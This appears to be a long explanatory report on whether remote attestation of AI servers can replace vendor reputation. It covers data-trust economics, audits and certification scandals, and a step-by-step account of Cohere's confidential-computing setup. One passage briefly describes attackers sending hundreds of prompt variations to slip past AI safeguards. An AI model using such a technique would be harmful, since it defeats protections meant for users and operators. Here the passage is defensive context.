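# Can remote attestation replace reputation when buying from small AI vendors?

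## What a buyer risks with an unknown AI vendor

Remote attestation lets a computer give a distant party signed evidence of the software it is running. The processor signs this evidence with a key that traces back to the chip maker, so the distant party doesn't have to take the word of whoever operates the machine. The hardware behind it dates from the early 2000s, but attestation became useful for large AI models when Nvidia built it into the H100, the first graphics processor (GPU) to support it.

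Small AI vendors ask customers to send them contracts, source code and medical notes, but they have no long record to show that doing so is safe. Remote attestation might let them offer evidence instead. Three parties matter in such a sale: the vendor, which sells the AI service; the buyer, the person or organisation that sends it data; and the host, which owns or runs the physical server. The host may be a cloud company or the vendor itself.

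### The path of a prompt

When a buyer sends a prompt to a hosted model, the buyer's software encrypts it with TLS, the protocol that also protects web banking, and a server on the vendor's side decrypts it on arrival. If the vendor later saves the prompt to disk, it can encrypt that copy too. Kerner (2026) points out in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that both protections have been routine for years. Neither protects the prompt while the server is processing it.

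To answer a prompt, a program on the server's main processor splits the decrypted text into tokens (words and fragments of words) and passes them to the GPU, which runs them through the model. The program then turns the result back into text. All of this happens on readable data. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, attributes this to the matrix multiplications inside a model, which need the actual values of the inputs and weights and produce the actual values of the output. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on data without decrypting it, would in principle remove the problem, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for AI at this scale and speed.

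While the prompt is in memory, the host's operating system can read it, as can the hypervisor (the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) and anyone with administrator rights over either. The vendor can also read it, because it installed the program that handles the prompt. The buyer is therefore exposed to two organisations if the vendor rents its servers, or to a single organisation that controls everything if the vendor owns them. The service may also create further copies if it looks up the buyer's stored documents or caches earlier prompts to save computation.

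*Mind the Trust Gap*, by Biderman, Narayan and Ré, describes messages to cloud models as sitting in plain text, open to inspection or storage. Most vendors may well never look, but a buyer cannot tell from outside whether a vendor kept a prompt or discarded it, because the answer is the same either way.

### Five claims

A buyer who sends the prompt anyway accepts five claims, whether or not the contract spells them out:

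1. Nobody at the vendor or the host reads the data.
2. The vendor does not keep the data or use it for training.
3. The model the buyer pays for is the model that answers.
4. The vendor's software is sound, and the vendor fixes its flaws.
5. The vendor will stay in business and honour its terms.

Claims 1 and 2 are separate. A vendor could keep its staff from seeing any conversation and still break claim 2, because automated systems can store prompts or add them to a training set.

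Claim 3 is about money as much as privacy, since large models cost more to run than small ones. A model's name alone can mislead a buyer about which model they are getting. Tinfoil, a start-up that hosts openly available models, introduced itself on the forum Hacker News in May 2025 in *Launch HN*, a post by Tanya, one of its founders. A commenter noticed that the "Deepseek-R1 70b" on offer was not the original R1, which has 671 billion parameters, but a much smaller Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. An informed reader could tell this from the "70b" in the name, so it was hardly deception, but a less informed buyer could still have paid for one model while believing it was another.

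A vendor's good intentions are not enough to establish claim 4. Biderman and colleagues built a private chat system around attestation and released the code, but warned readers not to deploy it without a full security review because nobody had audited it. As researchers, they had no reason to hide this. A young company with a product to sell has the same shortage of reviewers and less reason to disclose it.

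Another commenter on Tinfoil's launch questioned claim 5, asking why anyone should trust a start-up "who statistically is going to be gone in a year". If a vendor fails, the buyer could lose service, and the vendor's records could end up in someone else's hands. Claim 5 therefore matters more if claim 2 is false, because a vendor that never kept the data has none to leave behind.

### The disputes of September 2026

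Large firms, with their own lawyers and security departments, ran into the same claims in the autumn of 2026. One dispute was about data retention. Some of Anthropic's business customers had zero data retention agreements. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, in force from 9 June 2026, required those customers to accept 30 days' storage of prompts and outputs if they wanted its new, more capable models, including Claude Fable 5. Anthropic said it did this because some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards.

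Under the policy, staff could open a conversation only if Anthropic's systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A log that reviewers could not alter recorded every access, and data was deleted automatically after 30 days unless a safety investigation or a legal duty required otherwise. Customers could read these terms but not easily check that Anthropic followed them, although eligible organisations could add their own encryption keys and receive audit logs.

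In mid-September, The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears* described large customers demanding new guarantees or cutting back their use. Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026) gives the details. Nvidia reportedly limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive tasks and used its own Nemotron models for internal work. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm with many government contracts, barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, pressed for irrevocable guarantees that no data would be retained before it would offer the models in its own products. The report relied on unnamed sources, and neither the three customers nor the AI companies immediately responded to Reuters.

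Nothing in Reuters' account suggests that Anthropic had misused anyone's data. The company had changed its terms openly and with a reason. The demand for an *irrevocable* guarantee makes sense because a customer with zero retention in May had learned by June that the vendor could withdraw it for the models the customer most wanted. This worry concerns claim 5 as much as claim 2.

Anthropic published its answer on 1 September, before the press report. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a system for keeping the stored data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 customers and promised eligible ones zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the system was ready. It was in public beta by late November, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining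 your data* (2026). Customers encrypt the stored conversations with their own keys and set the access rules. Automated systems examine the conversations, but staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider cannot, and Anthropic does not train on them.

A customer that holds the storage, the keys and the access logs can check much of what it previously took on trust. But the model still has to process each prompt before the record reaches the customer's storage, so the customer has to trust Anthropic's statement that no copy stays behind.

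The other dispute was about training. In early September an unreleased OpenAI model resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize and concerns whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who is employed by Anthropic, had worked on closely related questions for almost a year. They had been putting all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant.

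*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, a blog post by Willison (2026), quotes both Buckmaster and OpenAI on whether OpenAI used the pair's Codex sessions. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether the model had trained on the sessions or had access to them. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and, by his account, got no answer. OpenAI said publicly that neither its researchers nor its AI agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release or accessed specific user data to solve the problem, and that the proofs differ significantly. It added that, although it was unlikely, "we cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models.

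*OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI denied any tie to the other research. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett) also reported a denial of all the allegations about the proof's origins. The newsletter Popular AI, in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (2026), found no evidence proving that the mathematicians' private work had trained the model, which seems a fair reading of what is public. The important point for a buyer is that there is also no evidence proving the work had not been used.

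OpenAI's statement was categorical about access (claim 1) but hedged about training (claim 2), presumably because a company can search its access records far more easily than it can trace whether one customer's drafts, stripped of names and mixed with much other data, influenced the weights of a later model. The usual promise about training does not fully cover this case either. Both companies say they do not train on customer data unless a company opts in, Reuters notes, but both also collect anonymised metadata to improve their products. Willison complains that AI companies do not explain what using data to "improve model performance" means. A buyer may therefore not know what the vendor's promise about training covers or whether the vendor keeps it.

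### When nobody knows the vendor

Nvidia could fall back on its own models, and Palantir had bargaining power. A company buying from a small vendor may have neither advantage. The vendor also has little to lose if it is caught cheating, because a firm's reputation is worth roughly the future income that cheating would put at risk, and a new firm has not yet built much of a reputation.

A commenter on Tanya's post, who worked for a company selling software to small and medium-sized businesses, said that one of the first questions on any sales call was how the language model used the customer's data and who had access to it. It was less clear what would count as a good answer. One participant with experience of banks argued that the whole industry already relies on trust in Microsoft, Amazon and Google, that there had been no known case in decades of those cloud companies breaking that trust,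 and that banks had no use for Tinfoil's product. But another, who claimed to have been chief technology officer of the world's largest bank, said that many global banks design their systems on the assumption that the cloud company is hostile.

These comments are anonymous and prove little about banks, but they show that the disagreement is over whether a long clean record is enough. A small vendor cannot produce such a record, so it has a chance only with buyers who want something else. Some larger companies now sell to those buyers too. Microsoft has pitched isolated cloud environments to worried customers, and the Canadian developer Cohere launched an encrypted service in September 2026.

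### Evidence in place of a promise

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor or GPU that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine and from its administrators. The hardware encrypts the TEE's memory, so an operator who inspects it sees ciphertext instead of the prompt. It also switches off the debugging tools that would otherwise let an operator watch a program run. Protecting data this way during processing is called confidential computing.

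A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the software and settings loaded into the TEE. The hash works as a fingerprint because changing one line of the program changes its value.

In remote attestation, the vendor's trusted execution environment (TEE) produces a report containing a measurement, which is a hash of the software it loaded. The report is signed with a key that traces back to the chip maker. The buyer's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one the vendor has published. It sends the prompt only if both checks succeed.

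Cloud companies introduced TEEs mainly so that their customers would not have to trust them. In AI services, that customer is the vendor, so a TEE used this way hides the buyer's prompts from the cloud host but not from the vendor. Tinfoil's founders say that on some cloud services, the vendor can by default log in to the protected machine remotely. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a data owner who can confirm which program is processing the data, and audit where that program sends it, needs to trust only the hardware and its provider. Without those checks, the data may still be confidential, but its owner also has to trust the company behind the model. For a buyer facing an unknown vendor, the vendor is a bigger worry than the host, and a TEE without those checks does not address it.

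Even with these checks, a buyer still has to trust someone. One sceptic asked Tinfoil whether this was really different from security by contract, with bigger contracts and more technology around them. A flaw in the chip, or a chip maker that could be coerced, would defeat the scheme. Tinfoil replied that anyone who uses a computer already trusts the chip maker to execute instructions faithfully, and that attestation extends this trust to the software on top. That is a reasonable answer, but it concedes that buyers must trust the chip. Biderman and colleagues openly acknowledge that they had to trust Nvidia and AMD, whose chips they used, and also Microsoft, the kind of party they had set out to exclude. Their demonstration ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with virtual-machine code that Microsoft does not publish.

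An attestation report is a signed statement about which software is on a chip at a given moment. It bears most directly on claims 1 and 2, so far as these depend on what that software does with a prompt, and on claim 3 if the measurement includes the model itself. The report identifies the vendor's code but does not show whether the code is good, so it helps with claim 4 only if someone competent reads the code. It cannot show that the vendor will be solvent next year. It remains an open question how much of the first three claims the evidence can support in practice and how much still depends on the vendor's reputation. The answer depends on what the measurement covers, who physically controls the server and who checks the evidence.

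## How reputation keeps a vendor honest, and why small firms lack it

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to show what can happen to trade when sellers know more than buyers about the goods. An owner knows whether a car is good or a "lemon", but a buyer doesn't, so both kinds sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they don't sell. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars stop selling too.

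The market can disappear. Suppose car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car is worth its quality to its owner and 1.5 times that to a buyer. Every sale would then benefit both sides. But at a price of 1, owners offer only cars with a quality below 1. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, so a buyer values one at 0.75 and refuses to pay 1. The same happens at every other price, so nobody trades.

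Buyers cannot see how carefully a vendor handles their data, just as they cannot see the quality of a used car. A careful vendor therefore can charge no more than a careless one, even though it spends money on security and gives up income it could have earned from the data. Akerlof counted the honest sales that never happen as a cost of dishonesty, on top of what cheated buyers lose. Honest small vendors would bear much of that cost.

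Institutions such as guarantees, licences and brand names limit the damage. A brand name lets customers punish a disappointing firm by no longer buying from it. How much this deters the firm depends on what their future business is worth to it.

### Why honesty has to be profitable

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the threat of lost business is enough to keep a firm honest. They assumed that there are no courts, that managers care only about wealth, and that all buyers learn of any cheating by the next time they buy. Even then, a firm will cheat if competition has pushed its price down to its costs, because the customers it loses were bringing in no profit. It stays honest only if it earns a continuing profit that is worth more today than the one-time gain from cheating.

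Buyers therefore have to pay more than good work costs to produce. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money". Rivals cannot eliminate it by charging less, because buyers who understand the firm's incentives would distrust the lower price. Instead, firms spend the premium on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as advertising or an expensive sign, and this spending works like collateral. Equipment that is hard to resell can also serve as collateral, but equipment on a short rental cannot. By this reasoning, a small AI vendor that rents GPUs by the hour and serves openly available models has put up very little collateral.

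The argument fails when a firm is about to close. If buyers know the date, no premium is large enough to keep the firm honest, because it has no later sales to lose. Klein and Leffler found that premiums can still work if the date is uncertain, although some buyers will be cheated in the firm's last period. A start-up with three months' cash may be in its last period, and its founders will know before its customers do. A firm that expects to grow, by contrast, needs a smaller premium because it has more to lose than its current sales suggest. Founders who believe in their company may therefore behave better than buyers would expect from its accounts.

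A newcomer also has to build a reputation, which Shapiro (1983) treated as an investment in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*. An earlier working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), explains the mechanism. Buyers judge a seller by its past quality, so they will pay a newcomer only the price of the poorest product. If they paid more, "fly-by-night" firms could enter, sell poor products at that higher price and leave. An honest newcomer therefore starts by selling at a loss, and the premium it earns later repays that loss with interest.

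For example, suppose a careful service costs $1,000 a year per customer to run, a careless one costs $700, and the interest rate is 10%. The newcomer loses $300 in its first year. It then needs a premium of $30 (10% of $300), so it charges $1,030.

This assumes that buyers always notice poor quality. Shapiro also considered qualities that are hard to detect even after purchase, such as safety features, and found that the premium must be divided by the chance that buyers notice. If that chance is one in ten, the premium rises from $30 to $300 and the price to $1,300. Privacy is at least as hard to observe as safety. A new vendor could handle data impeccably for years and gain little reputation from it, because its customers would see the same things as a careless vendor's customers.

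### The honesty condition in numbers

Rearranging Shapiro's result gives a simple condition. A firm stays honest if

qP/r ≥ G

Here G is the one-time gain from cheating, q is the chance of being caught, P is the yearly profit the firm would lose if caught, and r is the rate at which it discounts future profit. P/r is the present value of receiving P every year forever. At a rate of 10%, for example, a dollar a year is worth ten dollars today. The rate includes the risk that the firm will close, because the threat of losing profit doesn't deter a firm that never expects to earn it.

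The figures below are illustrative.

| Vendor | Chance of being caught (q) | Yearly profit (P) | Discount rate (r) | Amount at stake (qP/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.1 | $200,000 | 0.25 | $80,000 |
| Large | 0.3 | $1 billion | 0.1 | $3 billion |
| Small, secret misuse | 0.01 | $200,000 | 0.25 | $8,000 |
| Large, secret misuse | 0.01 | $1 billion | 0.1 | $100 million |

If the small vendor could sell its customers' data for $100,000, it would gain by cheating, because it has only $80,000 at stake. To remove the temptation, its yearly profit would have to rise to $250,000 or its chance of being caught to 12.5%. The large vendor has $3 billion at stake. Most of the difference comes from its larger profit, but it is also less likely to close and more likely to be caught, because more employees might talk and more journalists and regulators are watching it.

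Secret misuse of data can be very hard to detect, whatever the vendor's size. In the Navier–Stokes dispute, even the mathematicians concerned could not establish whether OpenAI had trained on their drafts. Rogerson's *Reputation and Product Quality* (1983) models reputation as spreading through word of mouth and the departure of dissatisfied customers, but customers who don't know that a vendor has copied their documents have no reason to complain or leave. If the chance of being caught is 1%, the small vendor's expected loss from cheating is $8,000 and the large vendor's is $100 million. But the large vendor also holds far more data, so it would gain more from cheating. Years of private documents from thousands of companies might well be worth more than $100 million to a firm training new models.

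The condition leaves out conscience, which most vendors presumably have. It also assumes that a firm loses all its profit when caught, although many companies survive scandals. Klein and Leffler also assumed that a disgraced firm cannot return to the same industry under a new name, which is hard to guarantee among software start-ups. The condition is still useful to a buyer who can judge the founders only by their incentives.

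### Contracts with firms that cannot pay

A contract can forbid the vendor to keep prompts or train on them, and set damages for doing so. But Macaulay's *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* found that business people seldom used legal sanctions to settle disputes. A buyer also has to discover the breach before suing, so damages for secret misuse depend on the same small chance of discovery, q, as the loss of reputation.

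Even a buyer who wins a lawsuit may not collect the damages. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a firm treats any liability larger than its assets as equal to its assets. A firm with $30,000 has no more reason to avoid causing $100,000 of harm than to avoid causing $30,000. If the small vendor in the table has $30,000 in the bank, a damages clause raises the amount at stake from $80,000 to $83,000, whether the contract specifies $30,000 or $10 million. Some start-ups have more because they have raised millions, but they plan to spend that money.

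Shavell's model concerns accidents, so it applies most directly to leaks and security flaws. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm it causes, the poorest firms take no care, and the others take more care the more they own. A negligence rule works better because a firm that has taken proper precautions owes nothing. Even a firm that could not pay for the full harm may then find the precautions worth their cost. This suggests that a contract with a small vendor should list specific precautions and make the vendor liable for skipping them, though someone would still have to check whether it had taken them.

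### Audits and questionnaires

Many buyers ask for an outside audit. The most common in the United States is SOC 2, in which an accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Auditors read policies and test samples of records. They may check who had access to the live systems, whether someone approved each software change, and whether the company closed departing employees' accounts. Every SOC 2 audit covers security, but the company decides whether to include confidentiality and privacy.

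ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body audits how a company identifies and handles its risks, issues a certificate valid for three years, and returns each year for a shorter audit. The company pays for the audits. A start-up typically spends tens of thousands of dollars, including preparation and software, which is a substantial part of the small vendor's $200,000 profit.

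Underhill (2026), in *SOC 2 Compliance Is Reshaping Enterprise Procurement*, reported that large companies increasingly rely on SOC 2 audits to evaluate vendors' security. Constantin (2026), in *While tech week talks AI*, described AI start-ups losing deals because they lacked a report. That article is weak evidence of how often this happens, because it was prompted by an advertising campaign making the same point for Scytale, which sells compliance services.

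An audit probably raises the chance of catching careless or clumsy misuse, but it is much less effective against a vendor that intends to deceive. An auditor can confirm that the vendor has a deletion policy and that a deletion job ran on the sampled days, but cannot easily rule out that someone copied the data first. The audit also covers only a past period, and the vendor can change its software the day after the auditor leaves.

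Security questionnaires are cheaper but weaker. The buyer sends questions about encryption, access and data retention, and the vendor answers them. A false answer may help the buyer in court later, though recovery is again limited to what the vendor can pay. Apart from that, the answers give the buyer no more assurance than the promises on the vendor's website, since both are unverified.

### Who gets certified

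A certificate is informative only if trustworthy firms obtain it more often than untrustworthy ones. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested this on the privacy seals that websites displayed in the 2000s. TRUSTe was the best-known seller of these seals, and BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau network, offered a competing one.

To measure trustworthiness independently of the certifiers, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its systems gave each site's sign-up form a unique email address and counted the messages that followed. They also installed the programs each site offered on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman compared the results with the certifiers' membership lists for about half a million of the most visited sites.

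Of 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of roughly 528,000 sites without the seal. The difference remained statistically significant after Edelman controlled for traffic and type of site. It was also significant among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests. The seal apparently became less selective over time. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. These historical figures are based on the assumption that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

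BBBOnLine did better, with 3 untrustworthy sites out of 287. Edelman attributed this to stricter checks, including a requirement to join a local bureau, whereas TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments. But the advantage was not statistically significant, and the estimate was reversed among sites with forms or downloads. The stricter process was also slow, and BBBOnLine later closed its privacy seal to new applicants.

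TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings when an early version circulated. It replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It also objected to the use of SiteAdvisor as a yardstick, saying that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes erred on the side of calling sites untrustworthy. This objection has some force, because a site could bombard its users with email and still follow TRUSTe's rules, and Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

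TRUSTe's reply was less reassuring about the four untrustworthy members Edelman had named. TRUSTe said that two had left the programme, one had been listed because of a database error, and the fourth was still certified. In the comments below the reply, a TRUSTe representative added that some companies were no longer in the programme because Edelman had pointed them out.

Later evidence supported the suspicion that TRUSTe's checks were lax, though not Edelman's percentages. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in 2014 that TRUSTe had failed to carry out more than 1,000 promised annual recertifications between 2006 and 2013. A final order from the FTC (2015) barred the company from misrepresenting its certification process.

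Unlike sellers of web seals, SOC 2 auditors are licensed accountants who must meet professional standards, and they write a detailed report that a buyer can read. Edelman's result may therefore not apply to them. But like seal sellers, they are paid by the applicant, so an auditor that turns an applicant away, or insists on slow and expensive checks, risks losing the fee to a more lenient competitor.

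### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a popular compliance start-up, of taking that leniency to its extreme. Delve sold AI tools that promised to get companies through SOC 2 and similar audits quickly. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleged that the company faked evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and that certification firms merely signed them. Analytics Drift reported that, according to the accusations, 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were 99.8% identical, down to their grammatical errors.

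Delve disputed the claims and, according to Inc., attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. Templates could explain much of the shared wording, but they would not account for the invented evidence that was also alleged. Several of Delve's customers, including the AI coding company Lovable, announced that they were moving to other providers. Hills reported that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, cut ties with it over a breakdown of trust, although the allegations were still contested.

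Even if the allegations prove false, the case shows why it is difficult for buyers to rely on a start-up's investors and auditors. Delve had a $300 million valuation and a well-known investor, and its customers may have passed on its reports in good faith. Akerlof described how new ventures in India used to approach an established managing agency because its reputation would encourage investors. Start-ups similarly borrow credibility from investors and auditors, who may not have looked closely. On Klein and Leffler's reasoning, a vendor that spends months of work on an audit shows that it expects to stay in business long enough to recover the expense, so a certificate that takes a few days is much weaker evidence of that.

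### Insurance

Unlike an auditor, an insurer loses its own money if the vendor is careless. It can also compensate a buyer when the vendor can't. But small firms have little reason to buy enough insurance. In Shavell's example, a firm with $30,000 in assets that insures against $100,000 of liability spends 70% of the premium on losses it would never have had to pay.

A buyer can make insurance a condition of the contract, as governments do for drivers. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that insurance requirements tend to reduce risk when insurers can observe how careful a firm is, and to weaken firms' incentives to take care when insurers cannot. Such requirements may also shut out firms with few assets, including some honest newcomers. Insurance also does little about deliberate misuse, because policies commonly exclude intentional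 wrongdoing.

Shavell contrasted safety devices, which an insurer can often verify cheaply, with conduct that is harder to observe, such as how well a firm trains its operators. A buyer mostly wants to know about an AI vendor's conduct, including what its administrators look at and what its software does with a prompt after answering it. Remote attestation would let an insurer or a buyer check part of this from a distance, by identifying the software that receives the prompt.

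## How remote attestation works, step by step

Cohere has published enough about Model Vault Encrypted, a service it launched in September 2026, for an outsider to follow one request from start to finish. Each customer gets its own servers with Nvidia H100 GPUs, on which Cohere offers openly available models such as Qwen and GPT-OSS. Cohere is much larger than a typical start-up, but a small vendor could rent similar hardware and follow the same steps.

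### Starting the protected machine

The server's processor first creates a confidential virtual machine, which is a whole virtual machine inside a trusted execution environment. Intel's technology for this is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Cohere uses both. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key it generates for that machine alone. The host can still shut the virtual machine down.

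The processor then measures the virtual machine's firmware, the first software that the machine loads. The firmware measures the next piece of software before starting it, and each layer does the same until the program that runs the AI model has started. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, calls this "layered attestation". The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published it in January 2023 as RFC 9334. The document defines a common vocabulary for attestation but doesn't specify the details of protocols.

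Each layer typically adds its measurement to a register like this:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component)

The register's final value depends on every component and their order. Each layer records the next one before starting it, so a tampered program cannot remove the record of its own loading. It also cannot return the register to an approved value, because it would have to find an input that produces a specific hash.

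Intel's TDX keeps its measurements in five registers. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* explains that the first two cover the virtual firmware and its configuration, the next two cover the operating system, and the last covers the software that runs the model.

Cohere's AMD servers run on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where attestation is less direct. The AMD chip measures only a piece of Microsoft firmware called a paravisor. The paravisor runs a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip in many PCs, which records the operating system and the rules about which programs may run. The virtual TPM signs these records with its own keys, and the AMD report ties those keys to the measured paravisor. A buyer whose prompts go to these servers therefore relies on Microsoft's code to correctly record the software that loads after the paravisor. Biderman and colleagues relied on Microsoft's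 code in the same way in their demonstration. Cohere's *Security Model* acknowledges that some of the cloud platform's firmware is closed source.

### Signing the report

Cohere's software generates a pair of keys inside the confidential virtual machine. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only a holder of the private key can decrypt it, and the private key stays in protected memory. The software then requests an attestation report and supplies the public key to include in the evidence, which ties the key to the measurement.

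On AMD chips, a separate security processor signs the report. Its firmware derives the signing key from secrets unique to the chip and from the firmware's version number. On Intel chips, a small protected program called the quoting enclave signs the report.

*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) points out that AMD's firmware does not interpret the field that the virtual machine fills in. It signs whatever the software supplies. The signature shows that software with a particular measurement supplied a particular value. It doesn't show how the software generated the key or whether anyone else has a copy, so someone has to read the software to find out.

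### Checking the report before sending the prompt

The buyer runs a program from Cohere, called a proxy, on its own computers. Before sending a prompt, the proxy fetches the server's public key together with the evidence or a verifier's signed result. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes what has to be true before the proxy trusts the key:

1. The signatures lead back through a chain of certificates to AMD or Intel for the processor, and to Nvidia for the GPU.
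2. The host cannot use debugging tools on the virtual machine, and the GPU is in confidential mode.
3. The processor's firmware has an acceptable patch level.
4. The measurements match the reference values for an approved version of the software.
5. The evidence contains a random number, or nonce, that the verifier chose for this check, so a recording of an old report would fail.
6. The evidence covers the public key that the proxy is about to use.

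If the checks pass, the proxy encrypts the prompt to that public key using Oblivious HTTP, a protocol that lets intermediate machines forward a request without reading it. Otherwise, it sends nothing. The intermediate machines can still see the model's name and the timing and size of each message, according to Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*.

Attestation can succeed even when the firmware is not fully up to date. On AMD hardware, the approved policy sets minimum versions. On Intel hardware, an out-of-date patch level produces a warning, and Cohere advises customers with sensitive work to check which known flaws apply.

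Cohere's web app also displays a green shield beside each protected model. The company warns that the shield is only informational, because nothing ties it to the connection that carries the buyer's prompts. A buyer who relies on the shield is trusting Cohere to report the result accurately.

### Passports and background checks

RFC 9334 divides this work into roles, and one organisation can hold several of them.

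| Role | Task | In Cohere's service |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | The confidential virtual machine and its GPU |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware | AMD or Intel, and Nvidia |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | Cohere for its software, Nvidia for the GPU's firmware and driver |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence | The proxy (AMD) or Intel Trust Authority (Intel), both with help from Nvidia's service |
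| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The buyer, through the proxy |

Cohere supplies the reference values for its own software, so a match shows only that the server is running what Cohere approved. For the GPU, Nvidia is the endorser, reference value provider and verifier.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways of arranging these roles. In the passport model, the server sends its evidence to a verifier and receives a signed result that it can show to anyone, as a traveller shows a passport that a government issued after checking a birth certificate. In the background-check model, the server gives its evidence to the relying party, which passes it to a verifier, much as an employer checks an applicant's claims with previous employers.

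Cohere uses the passport model on Intel hardware. Intel Trust Authority, an online Intel service, sends the virtual machine a nonce, checks the evidence and issues a signed token. The proxy checks Intel's signature on the token but sends no nonce of its own. It relies on the token's expiry after a few minutes to ensure that the token is recent.

On AMD hardware, Cohere uses a variation on the background check in which the relying party and the verifier run on the same machine. The proxy sends its own nonce and checks the processor's evidence itself. It uses Nvidia's online service only for the GPU.

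The passport model requires the buyer to trust Intel's online service as well as its chips. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a cautious relying party can first ask a verifier to attest to the verifier's own software. Intel similarly lets a customer submit a token and receive evidence that every component involved in issuing it ran unmodified code inside SGX, an older Intel trusted execution environment. This would help against a rogue administrator at the service, but the buyer still depends on Intel because it makes the SGX hardware.

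The AMD arrangement needs fewer outside services, but Cohere supplies the verifier, which is a proxy program. A buyer who distrusts Cohere therefore has to inspect the proxy or rely on somebody who has. Cohere also hosts a proxy for demonstrations, but a buyer who uses it doesn't control the machine that makes the checks.

### What the GPU adds

The confidential virtual machine must send the prompt to the GPU over a connection that the host could tap. Nvidia's confidential mode protects the data in transit and restricts access to it once it arrives. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), researchers at IBM and Ohio State University worked out how this operates on the H100.

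Nvidia's driver, running inside the virtual machine, first agrees on secret keys with a processor on the GPU through SPDM, a protocol for secure sessions with hardware devices. To send data to the GPU, the virtual machine encrypts it and places it in a shared area of memory called a staging buffer. The GPU collects the data and decrypts it. Results return the same way. The host can read the staging buffer, but the buffer contains only ciphertext.

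The data is no longer encrypted inside the GPU. The H100 blocks outside access to a protected region, which can cover about 90% of its memory, and erases the memory before another virtual machine uses it. Nvidia considered it impractical for an attacker to open the chip package and probe the connections to the memory, so it did not encrypt the memory to prevent this. Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management* suggests otherwise, listing memory-encryption keys for both the CPU and the GPU, although Cohere's encrypted vaults run on H100s. A buyer should treat the GPU's memory as protected by access controls rather than encryption.

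Nvidia's mode requires a confidential virtual machine on the CPU. The virtual machine holds the readable prompt before the GPU receives it, along with the keys for the encrypted session. A host that could read the virtual machine's memory would obtain both, so a flaw in Intel's or AMD's protection also undermines Nvidia's.

The GPU produces its own attestation report, which contains its identity, security settings and firmware measurements. It signs the report with a key derived from an identity that Nvidia burned into the chip during manufacture. The GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, but Nvidia may have signed a version before discovering a flaw in it. The report allows a verifier to reject such a version.

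Cohere combines the evidence from the CPU and the GPU. RFC 9334 calls this kind of server a composite device, in which a lead attester collects evidence from the other parts and describes how they fit together. The buyer relies on the measured software in the virtual machine to collect evidence from the same GPU that will process the prompt.

Outsiders can check little of Nvidia's design. Gu and colleagues could modify and study only the driver's kernel module, the one open-source component. They pieced together much of the rest from patents and presentations, but these sources conflicted about which GPU processor generates the attestation report. They concluded that the difference doesn't affect users, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary.

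### At start-up or on every request

Kerner found it unclear at launch whether verification happened once, when the server started, or on every request. Cohere's documentation largely answers the question. The server measures most of its software as it starts, and in every session the proxy verifies the evidence before sending data. Each response also includes an attestation certificate, which the buyer's software can check and keep. This certificate arrives after the server has received the prompt, so it can reveal a problem but cannot stop that prompt from reaching the wrong software.

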